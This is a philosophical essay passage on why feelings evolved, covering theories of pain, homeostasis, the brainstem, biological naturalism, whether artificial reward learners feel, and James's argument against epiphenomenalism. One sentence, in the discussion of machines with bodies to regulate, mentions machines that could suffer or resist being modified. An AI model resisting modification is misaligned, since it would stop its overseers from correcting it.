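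Klein and Barron largely concede the removal test. They think a room-cleaning robot has no experience, even if we can describe it as moving, locating itself and mapping its surroundings. They say the same of slime moulds and pea plants, and they think *C. elegans* probably lacks an interface because its drives run in parallel and inhibit each other, which amounts to a weighted sum. In their view, an animal has experience only if it solves the problem through a particular transformation, which they call π and which nobody has yet identified. They leave open whether any artificial system uses π.

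On this theory, if feeling adds anything, it adds whatever makes π better than other solutions. Klein and Barron suggest that π is efficient and copes well with evolutionary change. A lineage that evolves a new sense organ or an extra pair of limbs can feed the new information into the existing interface, without solving the whole problem of choosing actions again. This is a good reason for selection to favour such an interface, but it is a reason to favour experience only if their starting assumption is true.

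### Feelings as signals and as ends

No animal can measure its own fitness, so Moncoucy and colleagues propose that feelings first evolved as approximate private signals of it. On their view, the unpleasantness of hunger both signals that the body is in a bad state and motivates the animal to find food. They also hold that an internal signal becomes a feeling only when other brain systems use it to learn, remember and compare.

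Their main evidence is pain asymbolia, a rare condition in which people recognise pain but do not mind it. These people show no distress, do not ask for a painful stimulus to stop, and fail to protect themselves in the usual ways, even from something that could cause lasting damage. The condition typically follows damage to the connections between two regions of the cortex, the cingulate and the insula. Surgeons have produced something similar by removing part of the cingulate cortex to treat severe chronic pain. Afterwards, patients say the pain is still there but no longer bothers them.

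Moncoucy and colleagues conclude that an animal must feel damage as bad, not just detect it, to look after its body. Kolodny and colleagues also mention an opposite case, in which a patient with damage to a part of the cortex that deals with touch felt the unpleasantness of pain without the sensation. Recognising pain and minding it therefore seem to depend on partly different brain processes.

Asymbolia comes close to a real-life removal test, because patients lose the unpleasantness of pain and much of their protective behaviour. But the brain damage also disrupts the circuits that turn a warning into action, and these might have produced both the behaviour and the unpleasantness. To show that the feeling itself caused the behaviour, we would need to remove the feeling while leaving those circuits intact, and nobody knows how to do that or whether it is possible. Kolodny and colleagues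 also cite the fact that people born with little or no sensitivity to pain tend to die early, but this evidence has a similar problem, because these people lack information about injury as well as the feeling.

Moncoucy and colleagues accept that signals could in principle work without being felt, so they add a second step to their argument. Once animals have feelings that guide them, they can start to seek those feelings for their own sake. People eat sugar when they don't need energy, and go bungee jumping for the thrill. The feeling then stops being a reliable guide to fitness, much as exam results become a poor guide to a school's teaching once the school teaches only for the exam. Moncoucy and colleagues compare this to runaway sexual selection, in which a preference can drive the evolution of a trait well beyond its original use.

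They argue that we cannot fully explain such behaviour without mentioning how the experience feels, because the experience is what the person is after. A bungee jumper wants a thrill and isn't trying to stimulate particular receptors in the brain. This is true, but it doesn't show that the thrill is more than brain activity. A thirsty person can want water without ever having heard of H₂O, even though water is H₂O.

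Simulated learners also pursue things that do not increase their fitness. The learner that Singh and colleagues rewarded for being near a half-open box kept opening boxes without food. In one of Kanagawa and Doya's simulations, animals evolved an attraction to pits in which many of them died. Unlike these learners, a bungee jumper imagines a future state of mind and plans how to reach it. But a system might represent and seek one of its own internal states without feeling it, so the removal test applies here too.

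Moncoucy and colleagues reply that such a system is logically possible but would have needed a different evolutionary history from ours. That would be a good answer if we knew that feeling played a causal role in our own evolution.

### A broadcast of what the animal has just done

Tecumseh Fitch notes in *Why evolve consciousness?* (2022) that a brain works on many possible actions at once but carries out only a few. He suggests that a core function of consciousness is to inform the whole brain which actions it has performed, so that each circuit can learn from the result.

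Suppose three circuits in a bee's brain are each preparing a different action: landing on a yellow flower, landing on a white flower, and flying home. The bee lands on the yellow flower and finds no nectar. If the circuits receive only the signal "worse than expected", all three may weaken, although two of them had nothing to do with the mistake. If they also receive the signal "landed on yellow", only the circuit for that action needs to change. The dopamine responses that Schultz and colleagues recorded could not provide this second signal by themselves, because they showed how good an event was but not what it was.

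Fitch and colleagues connect this with the way conscious experience seems to come as a single stream, even though the brain does many things at once. A broadcast about what the animal has just done would have to leave out the actions it only considered.

The problem is real, but solving it doesn't require feeling. The simple learner that follows the replicator equation raises the probability of the action it has just taken and lowers the others, and it needs only a record of which action it took to do this. In a large brain, that record would have to reach many circuits, which is close to what Block calls access. Fitch's proposal therefore explains well why some information should become widely available after an action, but not why making it available should feel like anything.

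### Where the predictions differ

None of the five proposals shows that its mechanism needs feeling, but the mechanisms differ enough to test. Kolodny and colleagues state their main prediction explicitly, while some of the other predictions follow less directly from the proposals.

| Proposal | Proposed job of feeling | What we should find |
|---|---|---|
| Kolodny and colleagues | To make competing plans pay for control | A record of confidence in the brain, separate from reward, that pain runs down and pleasure restores |
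| Cabanac | To put all needs on one scale | Consistent rates of exchange between different needs |
| Klein and Barron | To bring needs, senses and movement into one framework | Separate values for separate needs, in animals that also correct for their own movement |
| Moncoucy and colleagues | To signal fitness, and later to be a goal | Animals that seek some experiences even when this reduces their fitness |
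| Fitch | To broadcast what the animal has done | Poor learning when the brain does not register consciously which action it took |

Cabanac's proposal conflicts most directly with Klein and Barron's. Suppose a bee will accept one extra degree of heat for either 5% more sugar or 2 milligrams more pollen. If she uses a single scale, she should be indifferent between the two rewards, and a consistent preference for one would count against a single scale. Researchers would have to measure all three choices in the same conditions, though. Brown and Birch point out that a bee might demand more sugar to stay on a hot surface than to return to one she remembers, because pain she is feeling now may hold her attention more strongly.

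Kolodny and colleagues differ from Cabanac over plans that offer the same reward and cause the same pain. On Cabanac's single scale these plans are equally good, so an animal should be equally ready to give up either. If plans have confidence accounts, as Kolodny and colleagues propose, pain should make the animal give up an untested plan sooner than one that has often worked. An experimenter could test this by training rats on two routes to the same food, one much more familiar than the other, and then making both equally unpleasant. Both routes would need the same expected reward, since otherwise ordinary values would explain the difference.

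Fitch's proposal differs from the others in its timing. It gives consciousness a role once the action is under way or over, whereas in Cabanac's account feeling plays its part while the animal is choosing. Fitch's proposal implies that if experimenters could keep people from noticing which of two movements they had just made, those people would choose normally but learn badly from the result. The masking experiments of Skora and colleagues do not test this, because their participants knew what they had done and were unaware only of the symbol they had responded to.

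Moncoucy and colleagues make the least distinctive prediction, since any learner with an imperfect proxy for fitness may pursue that proxy too far. Their use of asymbolia suggests a more distinctive one, that people with the condition, who do not mind pain, should have trouble learning to avoid new sources of injury even when they can describe the danger accurately.

Kolodny and colleagues also predict that adding pain-like penalties to an artificial actor-critic learner would improve its performance. This experiment would be a good test of their mechanism, but it would reveal little about whether feeling is useful, because the penalties might improve performance without the program feeling anything. They leave open whether anyone could add such penalties without also creating the pattern of activity they identify with pain, and they urge care for that reason.

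A more direct test would compare the trade-offs people make with and without conscious feelings, as researchers have done for conscious and unconscious vision. Brown and Birch are not sure that anyone has tried. Experimenters can show people a picture without their consciously seeing it, but have no reliable way to cause a pain that people don't consciously feel. Researchers still dispute whether unconscious pain or pleasure is possible.

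## Does it matter that the learner must keep itself alive?

A program that learns from reward can fail thousands of times without harm, whereas an animal that keeps making bad choices dies. Some researchers think this difference is why animals feel and such programs do not. On their view, experience began with the regulation of a living body, not with learning as such. In the McGovern Institute's *Searching for self* (2025), the neuroscientist Fan Wang says that a driverless taxi feels no pain when it crashes, but people who hurt themselves feel pain, hate it and then learn.

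Regulation can't be enough by itself, because a thermostat regulates the temperature of a room and few people think the thermostat feels cold. So these theories also have to explain how an organism comes to feel the needs it has.

### Sensing the state of the body

The neuroscientist Antonio Damasio has argued since the early 1990s that consciousness grows out of feelings such as hunger, thirst and pain. In *Sensing, feeling and consciousness*, Damasio and Damasio (2024) call these homeostatic feelings the "inaugural" events of consciousness, through which an organism learns that it exists, how well it is doing and what it might need to do next.

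*The physiology of interoception and its adaptive role in consciousness* (Singer and Damasio, 2025) describes how the body might produce such feelings. Interoception is the nervous system's sensing of the inside of the body. One of its main routes is the vagus nerve, which connects the brainstem with the heart, lungs, gut and other organs. About 80% of the nerve's fibres carry signals towards the brain. These signals reach the nucleus tractus solitarius, a part of the brainstem that forms a map of the organs.

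Most fibres in the vagus nerve lack myelin, the insulation that makes nerve signals fast and precise. Chemicals in the surrounding tissue can therefore influence a signal anywhere along the fibre, so the signal can vary by degrees. A few parts of the brain also lack the usual barrier between brain and blood. In one of them, the area postrema, cells detect toxins in the blood and can trigger vomiting. Singer and Damasio say that the body and the nervous system "comingle" in such places, whereas vision only produces a picture of something outside the body.

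On this account, a body short of sugar has a need, and the animal feels hungry when the shortage changes the brain's map of the body. Singer and Damasio call such feelings "spontaneously conscious". Their main argument is that a feeling could not guide the animal's response unless the animal knew about it. For example, people feel worse when an infection is more severe, which makes them protect themselves until they recover. Bacteria also regulate themselves, but Damasio says in *Does Consciousness Require a Body?* (Nautilus, 2026) that they sense without feeling, because only a nervous system can represent the state of the body.

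The anatomy is mostly well established, but the claim that it gives rise to feeling is not. Singer and Damasio say that fibres of the vagus nerve monitor acidity, among other things, yet *Interoception as a Mechanism Linking Anxiety, Cardiovascular Disease, and their Co-Occurrence* gives blood acidity as an example of a signal outside awareness. According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, Pavlov and other Russian physiologists found that most signals from inside the body remain unconscious. Comingling therefore can't be sufficient for feeling. Singer and Damasio say that homeostatic feelings arise when the body moves significantly out of balance, which may explain why people don't notice small changes but doesn't explain why they feel large ones.

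The argument about guidance has a similar gap, because it shows only that the systems that control behaviour need access to information about the body. According to a review of *The Four Realms of Existence*, LeDoux describes much the same loops between body and brain as Damasio does, but does not mention hunger or thirst as feelings.

### Need as felt uncertainty

The neuropsychologist Mark Solms tries to close this gap by explaining the function of feeling instead. In *The Hard Problem of Consciousness and the Free Energy Principle* (2019), he agrees with Chalmers that explaining vision or memory leaves experience unexplained. He thinks this is because people can see, learn and remember unconsciously. But nobody, he says, has heard of a feeling that you cannot feel, so explaining the function of feeling would explain something that is always conscious.

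In Solms's theory, feeling is an extended form of homeostasis. An organism has to stay within the limits compatible with life even in situations it can't predict. It feels unpleasure when it expects to become more uncertain and pleasure when it expects to become less uncertain. The formal version of the theory uses the free energy principle, a mathematical theory of how living things keep themselves in order by reducing uncertainty. As *From hidden springs to endless oceans* (Sladky, 2026) describes Solms's view, reflexes and simple homeostasis can regulate basic quantities, but a complex organism does better with states that also differ in quality.

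Solms thinks a feeling and the physical process behind it are the same thing, which appears as a process from outside and as a feeling from the organism's own point of view. He therefore denies that the brain produces feelings as the liver produces bile. On his view, a need that the organism regulates through such a process would simply be a felt need.

This argument relies too much on the word "feeling". Feelings are felt by definition, but a system could signal a need without feeling anything. Keramati and Gutkin's homeostatic learner has such a signal, and adding an estimate of uncertainty would give us no obvious reason to think that it had started to suffer. Solms therefore needs independent evidence that the process he describes is the one we feel, and he looks for it in the brainstem.

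### The brainstem and the cortex

Most theories place consciousness in the cerebral cortex, the folded outer layer of the brain. Large injuries to the cortex impair consciousness, but a small injury to the brainstem can abolish it. The smallest injuries that cause coma are in or near the parabrachial nuclei, two groups of cells in the middle part of the brainstem. Giuseppe Moruzzi and Horace Magoun showed that stimulating the core of a cat's brainstem activates the cortex.

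Cottier (2026) explains in *Are the roots of consciousness hidden in the ancient deep brain?* why this has not settled the matter. Neuroscientists who favour the cortex as the source of consciousness accept that consciousness needs the brainstem, but they regard the brainstem as a power supply. On their view, losing the brainstem ends consciousness just as unplugging a lamp puts out its light, even though the plug does not produce the light.

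Children with hydranencephaly, who are born without a cortex, provide a better test. The neuroscientist Bjorn Merker joined an online group for their families and read more than 26,000 of its messages. He also spent a week with five of the families and recorded four hours of video. The children smiled, laughed, cried and preferred particular toys and tunes. Some had apparently learned to kick hanging trinkets to make a noise. During seizures they stopped responding, and their parents could easily tell when a child was "back".

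Merker had to infer these children's feelings from their behaviour, and LeDoux argues that the brain can control emotional behaviour without feeling, though it is hard to believe that the children feel nothing. The seizures are useful evidence because they show a difference between when the children are engaged with the world and when they are merely present. But this is also a difference in responsiveness, and the children cannot say what they experienced.

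Sal-Sarria, Solms and Turnbull (2026), in *When does consciousness arise?*, renew the case for the brainstem by giving separate roles to two systems. One keeps the brain awake. The other, the periaqueductal gray, surrounds a narrow fluid channel in the upper brainstem and gives the waking state its valence. In several mammal species, extensive damage to the periaqueductal gray removed nearly all behavioural signs of consciousness. Damage confined to it left animals awake but without emotional expression. Sal-Sarria and colleagues conclude that the two systems together are the minimum needed for feeling. Because both develop early, they think a fetus may begin to have simple feelings in the last three months of pregnancy.

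The evidence from damage is hard to interpret, though, because the periaqueductal gray also controls flight, freezing and vocal calls. An animal that has lost it might still have feelings but be unable to show them.

### Why stimulating the cortex rarely hurts

Pain offers a different kind of evidence, because surgeons can stimulate a patient's brain and ask what the patient feels. *Neuroscientists propose a surprising new home for consciousness* (Dolan, 2026) reports that stimulating the cortex can make people see light or hear sounds but almost never causes pain. This is surprising because painful events activate parts of the cortex. *Pain, cortex, and consciousness* (Devor, 2007) adds that widespread epileptic activity in the cortex does not cause pain and that damage to the cortex does not eliminate it. In a case from 2015, a patient with extensive damage to the areas usually associated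 with pain still felt pain fully.

Very small interventions in the brainstem can have large effects. In 2001 Devor and a colleague injected tiny amounts of anaesthetic into one part of the brainstem in rats, and the rats temporarily lost consciousness, muscle tone and their responses to pain.

Baron, Minert and Devor (2025), in *Pain and the evolutionary origins of subjective experience*, propose that raw consciousness began with pain and that the cortex later supplied it with more complex information. The message of pain, to fight or flee, is simple and already available at the first connection inside the central nervous system. Recognising a face takes much more computation, for which mammals need a cortex. Baron and Devor (2022), in *Might pain be experienced in the brainstem rather than in the cerebral cortex?*, similarly suggest that the cortex expanded because it was useful to a generator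 of consciousness that already existed below it.

The stimulation evidence is a problem for the view that one area of the cortex produces pain. It is less of a problem for the view that pain depends on a complicated pattern of activity across many areas, which an electrode might fail to reproduce. Pain asymbolia also complicates the case for the brainstem. People with this condition do not mind pain, and they typically have damage in the cortex, so the cortex seems to contribute to the unpleasantness that the brainstem theories most need to explain. The early availability of pain signals does not show where an animal feels pain, since the first connection for pain from a rat's leg is in the spinal cord, which probably feels nothing by itself.

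The brainstem may well be enough for simple feelings. Newen and Montemayor also regard basic arousal as a form of consciousness that doesn't depend on the cortex. But this would tell us where experience arises without showing that it arises because the brainstem regulates the body. The brainstem also keeps the brain awake, so injuries to it cannot easily show which of the two functions explains experience.

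Some human experience also seems to have little to do with regulating a self. Sladky discusses reports of "pure awareness", in which people describe being conscious without any sense of a self, a body or a point of view. He suggests that brain networks around the hippocampus can support such states when disconnected from the networks concerned with the body. These reports count against the claim that every experience is about how the organism is doing. They don't show that experience can occur without a living body, because they all come from people with living bodies.

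### Life or organisation?

The neuroscientist Anil Seth makes a broader claim in *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism*. He defines biological naturalism as the view that only living systems are conscious, though not necessarily all of them. He contrasts it with computational functionalism, the view that the right computations are enough for consciousness, whatever system carries them out.

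Functionalists often support their view with a thought experiment. Suppose surgeons replace a person's brain cells one at a time with silicon parts that respond to every input exactly as the original cells did. The person behaves as before. Replacing one cell would surely make no difference to their experience, so it is hard to see why replacing all of them should. If it makes no difference, experience depends on how the brain is organised rather than what it is made of.

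Seth reports Block's objection that the neuron-replacement argument is circular. If experience depends on living cells, it would change as the surgeons replaced them, and the person might not notice. Seth also doubts that a silicon part could do everything a neuron does. Neurons use nitric oxide, a gas that passes freely through cell membranes, so a silicon part would have to detect it at an unmanageable number of places. Some of a neuron's electrical signals also help protect the cell from harmful by-products of its metabolism, so its signalling is hard to separate from its survival.

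This is a good reason to doubt that anyone could build an exact silicon copy of a brain. It doesn't show that the features lost in copying matter for experience, and Seth accepts that his criticisms do not disprove functionalism.

Seth's proposal draws on the idea that the brain constantly predicts the state of the body in order to control it. In a passage that Sladky quotes, Seth describes the experience of having or being a body as a set of best guesses that evolved "to keep us alive". For Seth, regulation also extends down to individual cells, which must keep regenerating their own parts and the boundary between themselves and their surroundings. Biologists call this autopoiesis. On this view, an organism feels its needs because the predictions that make up its experience are part of how it stays alive.

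The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel examines this proposal in *The Appeal of (Semi-?) Biological Naturalism about Consciousness* (2026). He points out that an argument of this kind against conscious computers needs two premises: that ordinary computer systems cannot have a certain biological property, and that consciousness requires that property. He doubts both premises when the property is autopoiesis. He imagines a solar-powered robot that looks for sunlight, checks its parts for defects, orders new ones and snaps them into place.

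Seth replies that the robot relies on ready-made components, and that a robot able to make its parts from raw materials would be much closer to a living thing. Schwitzgebel answers that people also rely on ready-made components, such as vitamins they cannot make. He thinks that being biological may be a matter of degree, and that nobody has yet shown why experience should require any particular degree of it. That seems right. Seth's argument makes the second premise plausible, but it does not explain why rebuilding one's own parts should feel like anything.

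### Settling conflicts when there is something to lose

In *From chemistry to cognition*, Jeff Stibel (2026) tries to explain what a living body adds without making biological material a requirement. He distinguishes cognition, which deals with uncertainty about the world, from a separate line of evolution that protects the organism. He traces this second line to cell membranes and to the ways early cells avoided digesting themselves when food was scarce. He argues that consciousness arose when an organism had to settle conflicts between demands that affected its own survival.

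Suppose a hungry animal finds food in an exposed place and notices faint signs of a predator. It is drawn to the food but afraid to approach, and a mistake could be fatal. Its attention, heart rate, muscles and memory have to follow one decision for long enough to carry it out. Stibel calls this "settlement". Like the common-currency proposals, settlement requires the animal to compare different needs, but Stibel adds that the outcome must affect whether the system doing the comparing survives.

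He identifies feeling with this process: "The feeling is the settlement viewed from the inside." He argues that a neutral record of the animal's condition would not bind its different systems to one decision, because the decision has to be tied to the animal's own interests. A machine that only copied the resulting behaviour would have no experience, just as a computer simulation of flight produces no lift.

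Stibel's theory predicts that attention, readiness to act, memory and bodily arousal will shift together when an animal faces a serious conflict, and that these shifts will depend more on the conflict than on how much there is to see or hear. It also predicts that disrupting this coordination will impair the animal's control of its behaviour even if each system still works. Testing these predictions would be a good way to study how animals resolve conflicts, but it would not show that the coordination is felt, because Stibel's step from coordination to feeling depends on two meanings of "matter". A drought matters to a tree in that the tree may die, but it does not follow that the drought matters to the tree in the way thirst matters to a person.

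Self-preservation also explains some feelings better than others, because natural selection favours reproduction even when it endangers survival. A male peacock spider courts a female who may eat him. If he feels desire, it does not help keep him alive. Damasio and Damasio include desire among the homeostatic feelings, but mating, unlike water, is not necessary for an animal's survival.

### Do artificial reward learners feel anything?

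An artificial agent trained by reward seems to lack everything these theories consider important. Damasio says that a computer is not at risk of dying as long as it has electricity. Singer and Damasio add that most artificial networks use rapid, discrete signals and don't capture the slow, graded signals of interoception, though they accept that digital systems can sometimes imitate these very inefficiently. Stibel says that a reward learner pursues a target somebody else supplied, and that nothing that happens to it threatens its existence.

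Natural selection shaped animals' rewards, so animals did not choose their targets any more than programs did. Stibel argues that an animal's values are still its own because they rest on a condition that the animal itself has to maintain. A program's reward has no such connection with whether the program continues to exist.

A functionalist can accept all these differences and deny that they settle the question. If organisation is what counts, the test is whether the learner represents things as good or bad, compares its goals and uses the results flexibly, not whether it could die. Many reward learners would still be too simple to pass.

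In a 2023 review of whether AI systems could be conscious, Patrick Butlin, Robert Long and colleagues used scientific theories of consciousness to list properties that would each make a system more likely to be conscious. One is agency, which they describe as learning from feedback and choosing outputs to pursue goals, especially when this involves responding flexibly to competing goals. Seth notes that they assumed computational functionalism and acknowledged that their conclusions depend on it. Even on that assumption, learning from feedback is weak evidence of consciousness by itself, since the simplest reinforcement learning program does it.

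In 2014 the writer Brian Tomasik went further, arguing that existing reinforcement learners deserve a very small amount of moral weight because they learn from reward and punishment in a way that resembles how animals do. He thought such programs may have a trace of sentience if it comes in degrees, and that if it does not, we should still give a small probability to their being sentient. Giving them a little weight is reasonable under uncertainty, but the resemblance to animal learning may be misleading. A spinal cord also learns from punishment, and we cannot tell from the sign of a program's rewards whether to count it as suffering or enjoying itself.

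Sritriratanarak and Garcia (2025), in *On the evolutionary cognitive pressure for experiential awareness*, argue that animals needed to keep track of what is happening here and now, but that machines may never need to. An animal that imagines a predator uses some of the same brain circuits as one that sees a predator, and those circuits can set off a stress response automatically. If the animal didn't keep track of the present, it would react to its own imagination. Engineers can design a machine without these automatic reactions. Sritriratanarak and Garcia take no position on experience in the sense of what it is like to be in a state. Their argument concerns what an intelligent machine requires, so it doesn't show that existing machines feel nothing.

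### Machines with a body to regulate

If the problem with artificial agents is that they have nothing at stake, engineers could try to build ones that do. In 2019 Kingson Man and Damasio proposed building robots from soft, sensor-filled materials and making them keep their own bodies in good condition. They hoped that such machines might have something like feelings. Damasio now says that a vulnerable robot could develop consciousness, though its consciousness would differ from ours.

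How much this would achieve depends on what counts as a stake. Stibel discusses several machines that come part of the way, and Schwitzgebel's imagined robot goes further than any of them:

| System | What it regulates | What it still gets from outside |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reward learner | Nothing that it needs in order to exist | Its goal, energy and repairs |
| Homeostatic learner in a program | A number that stands for a bodily need | The number itself, which people can reset |
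| Agent with a fixed computing budget | Its use of the budget | The budget, which people can reset |
| Robot that must recharge or stop working | Its battery | Its controllers, sensors and repairs |
| Schwitzgebel's self-repairing robot | Its energy and its working parts | Ready-made components |
| Animal | Its energy and its own tissues | Food, including substances it cannot make |

Stibel thinks the homeostatic learner only monitors a substitute for a real need. The robot with a battery has a real need, but its efforts do not maintain the parts that make them possible. He does not think it matters what the learner is made of, and he compares carbon to a bird's feathers, which turned out to be unnecessary for flight. He accepts that meeting all his conditions would not necessarily prove that a machine was conscious. He also thinks engineers can use the conditions to see what to avoid if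 they don't want to build a machine that could suffer or resist being modified.

Feeling may not increase from the top of the table to the bottom, as a small change to the robot shows. Suppose an engineer secretly fits it with a backup battery that will never run out. The robot can no longer die from a lack of power, but its sensors, its controller and its search for the charger all work exactly as before. If feeling requires a real stake, the battery has removed the robot's hunger without changing anything inside its controller, which functionalists would find absurd.

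Similarly, a patient in intensive care can be in pain even while machines handle their breathing and feeding. Stibel or Seth could reply that the patient's cells are still keeping themselves alive. That may be true, but it would mean that feeling comes from the chemistry of cells rather than the choices of the whole organism. Bacteria have that kind of chemistry too, and Damasio thinks they feel nothing.

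The comparison with simulated flight doesn't settle the dispute either. A simulated aeroplane produces no lift, but a simulated calculator does add. If experience is like lift, a program will never feel hungry, however well it regulates a simulated body. If experience is like addition, regulating a simulated body might be enough for the program to feel hungry.

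## If feelings did nothing, why would they match what helps and harms us?

Burns hurt, and food tastes good to a hungry person. Most theories of what feelings are for assume that they affect what an animal does, but in the 1870s the biologist Thomas Huxley denied this. He compared consciousness to a locomotive's steam whistle, which has no effect on the engine that sounds it. On this view, called epiphenomenalism, a burn causes brain activity that both pulls the hand away and produces pain, and even a later fear of fire comes from another brain event rather than from the pain.

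Huxley started from a headless frog, which still makes sensible-looking movements although it probably feels nothing. He concluded that more complicated machinery of the same kind could account for everything people do. The writer George Henry Lewes reasoned in the opposite direction, arguing that because feeling seems to guide people's actions, some feeling must guide the spinal cord too. The American psychologist William James, in *Are We Automata?* (1879), thought such arguments could cancel each other out forever, so he looked for facts that would favour one side.

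### James's argument

His best evidence was the way pleasure and pain match what is good and bad for the body. He repeated the argument in *The Principles of Psychology* (1890), and it has four steps:

1. Things that harm the body mostly feel bad, such as burns, wounds, hunger and suffocation. Things that benefit it mostly feel good, such as eating when hungry and resting when tired.
2. If feelings affect behaviour, natural selection can explain this match. An animal that enjoyed suffocating would put its head under water and be dead within minutes.
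3. If feelings do not affect behaviour, selection cannot favour an animal whose burns hurt over one whose burns are delightful, because both pull away equally fast. The match would then be an unexplained coincidence.
4. The match is therefore evidence that feelings affect behaviour.

James credited the explanation in step 2 to the philosopher Herbert Spencer and others. He admitted many exceptions, such as the pleasure of getting drunk, but said they involve things that are not vital or not universal. He quoted a physiologist's remark that if all rivers ran with alcohol, people would have evolved either to hate it or to drink it safely.

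James also anticipated the reply that suffocation might feel terrible only because something is blocking the nervous activity that normally produces breathing, which would make the feeling just a symptom of the blockage. He answered that hunger and tiredness do not involve a blocked movement. He added that breathing might have become automatic through habits that feeling once guided. But the second answer assumes that animals inherit their ancestors' habits, which most naturalists then believed and biologists have since rejected.

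James's other evidence has held up less well. He thought a complex brain was so sensitive to slight influences that it would act almost at random unless feeling biased its actions towards the animal's interests. We now know that a reward signal can provide this bias whether or not anyone feels it. James also conceded that such a brain might act appropriately on average without help from feeling.

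Karl Popper later argued more simply that experience must be useful because it evolved, and useless features do not evolve. Mørch, in *The Evolutionary Argument for Phenomenal Powers* (2017), points out that useless features do evolve, as by-products of useful ones. James's argument is better because it is about why feelings match what helps and harms us, rather than why we have feelings at all.

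### Ten coin tosses or one

The argument's strength depends on how likely the match would be by chance. If a separate coin toss decided whether each of ten of James's examples, five harmful and five beneficial, felt good or bad, the chance that all ten feelings would match would be (1/2)¹⁰, or 1 in 1,024.

But the feelings may not be independent. Suppose a single law makes every brain state that causes approach feel one way and every brain state that causes avoidance feel the opposite way. Selection on behaviour has already made animals approach food and avoid burns, whatever they feel. Either all ten feelings will then match or all ten will be reversed, so the chance of a full match is 1 in 2.

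Mørch points out that feelings could also fail to match without being reversed, for example if harmful events felt neutral. If the law could attach a good, bad or neutral feeling to approach, and independently to avoidance, only one of the nine combinations would produce the match.

The table uses Bayes' rule to show how the match would change the confidence of someone who starts out only 10% sure that feelings affect behaviour. It assumes that the match was certain if they do.

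| If feelings do nothing, what sets them? | Chance of a full match | New confidence that feelings affect behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Ten separate coin tosses | 1 in 1,024 | 99% |
| One law with good, bad or neutral feelings | 1 in 9 | 50% |
| One law that is right or reversed | 1 in 2 | 18% |

Epiphenomenalists can reasonably reject the ten coin tosses, since they generally think that laws connect brain states with feelings. But only some such laws would explain why feelings match what helps and harms us. A law might attach pleasure to a certain rhythm of firing, which could occur both in brain states that make an animal approach and in ones that make it withdraw. Selection on behaviour would not then make the feelings match, and the match would again need a great deal of luck.

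### The same problem for the other side

The table also rests on a generous assumption about the rival view. Corabi argues in *The Misuse and Failure of the Evolutionary Argument* (2014) that every argument of this type fails. In *James's Evolutionary Argument* (2014), the philosopher William Robinson disagrees with much of Corabi's reasoning but accepts one central point about interactionism, the view that feelings are not physical but do affect the brain.

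If the laws of nature made pain cause approach and pleasure cause withdrawal, selection would favour animals that found burns pleasant, since those animals would pull away. Their behaviour would be just as useful as ours, but their feelings would be reversed. Natural selection cannot explain why our world does not have these laws. So even if feelings affect behaviour, the chance that they match what helps and harms us may be only 1 in 2.

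If each side has one law that could have gone either way, the match is equally likely on both views, so someone who started at 10% should stay at 10%. The argument still works against an epiphenomenalist who relies on ten separate tosses, because a 1 in 2 chance of a match is 512 times as high as a 1 in 1,024 chance.

Interactionists could add that pain causes avoidance. Mørch notes that epiphenomenalists could likewise add that whatever brain state causes avoidance also causes pain. Both additions predict the match, but neither explains why the law links pain to avoidance rather than to attraction. Mørch attributes this general criticism to Robinson's earlier work (2007) and to Corabi.

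Robinson still calls James's argument formidable, because epiphenomenalists have to explain the match or show that their rivals cannot. He also rejects Corabi's proposal to state the evidence in as much detail as possible, for instance by connecting a particular kind of cut with an exact shade of unpleasantness. We would not expect selection to fix such details, because once a cut hurts enough to make an animal avoid it, there is little pressure for it to hurt by a precise amount. Robinson seems right that the general match is what needs explaining.

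*Acquaintance, Parsimony, and Epiphenomenalism* proposes that we are directly acquainted with our pleasures and pains, and that this could explain why we form good and bad associations with things, even though the feelings cause nothing. The associations affect behaviour, so they can contribute to fitness. But it is hard to say how a pain can explain an association without helping to cause it. If a person would have formed a different association had a burn felt pleasant, the pain seems to have made a difference.

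### If a feeling is a brain state

Physicalists have a simpler way to explain how feelings have effects. If pain is a brain state, as water is H₂O, then pain has all the effects of that brain state. Pain can then move the body without an extra law linking the two, and selection for the brain state is also selection for pain.

If feelings were brain states, epiphenomenalism would be false, but Robinson doubts that this would explain the match. Suppose neuroscientists discover that pleasure is one pattern of brain activity and pain is another. For all we knew beforehand, the pattern that makes us approach food might have turned out to be pain, and we would have thrived even though eating hurt. Physicalists can reply that an identity needs no explanation, since nobody asks why Mark Twain is Samuel Clemens. According to Mørch, Robinson answers that identities between feelings and brain states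 remain puzzling in a way that this one is not. Many physicalists accept that they should at least explain why such identities seem puzzling, and they often attribute it to the special way people think about their own experiences.

One could also say that "pain" just means whatever state makes an animal avoid things. Pain would then go with avoidance by definition. But James's question seems to make sense, and it would not if this were all we meant by pain. Mørch therefore thinks that anyone who holds this view should defend it by analysing the word rather than by appealing to evolution.

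In *The Mind-Evolution Problem* (2018), the neurobiologist Yoram Gutfreund raises another objection to the identity view. An antelope that sees a lion has to run, and selection acts on how well it runs. In principle, we can explain its escape completely by describing its neurons and muscles. Calling some of that neural activity fear adds nothing to the explanation, so Gutfreund concludes that the identity view detaches consciousness from evolutionary theory.

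Gutfreund goes too far here. Someone who puts salt in soup puts in sodium chloride, whether or not they know any chemistry. Similarly, if fear is a kind of neural activity, whatever spread that activity also spread fear. But Gutfreund is right that the account of neurons and muscles would be the same even if fear were not neural activity. We therefore cannot learn from natural selection that feelings are neural activity, or which neural activity is felt.

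Gutfreund calls the question of how the mind emerged in evolution the mind-evolution problem, and he thinks we cannot solve it before we solve the hard problem. He also warns against using signs of human consciousness to identify consciousness in other animals. In the same way, someone who knew that pelicans have long wings and fly fast, but didn't know the physics of flight, might predict that falcons are slow because their wings are shorter.

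### Feelings that move us by their own nature

All these views allow that something that felt exactly like pain could have attracted us. Mørch finds this hard to believe. On her "phenomenal powers view", pain makes an animal try to avoid it simply because of how it feels, and pleasure attracts in the same way. Other motives can interfere, as when someone cleans a wound despite the pain.

If she is right, the laws could not have been reversed. Nothing that felt like pain could by itself make an animal want more of it, so selection would favour animals that felt pain at harmful things. The match would then be close to certain, as assumed in the table. Her explanation also uses one general principle instead of a separate law for each feeling. Megill (2013), in *An Argument Against Epiphenomenalism*, similarly uses the regular connection between pain and avoidance to argue that feelings have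 their causal powers necessarily.

Mørch supports her view with a thought experiment. Maya was born unable to feel pain and has grown up in isolation. She knows that pain goes with certain states of the body, but not that people avoid it. Doctors cure her, and she then steps on a nail. Mørch thinks Maya would know from this single experience that such a feeling will make anyone try to avoid it, unless they have some other motive.

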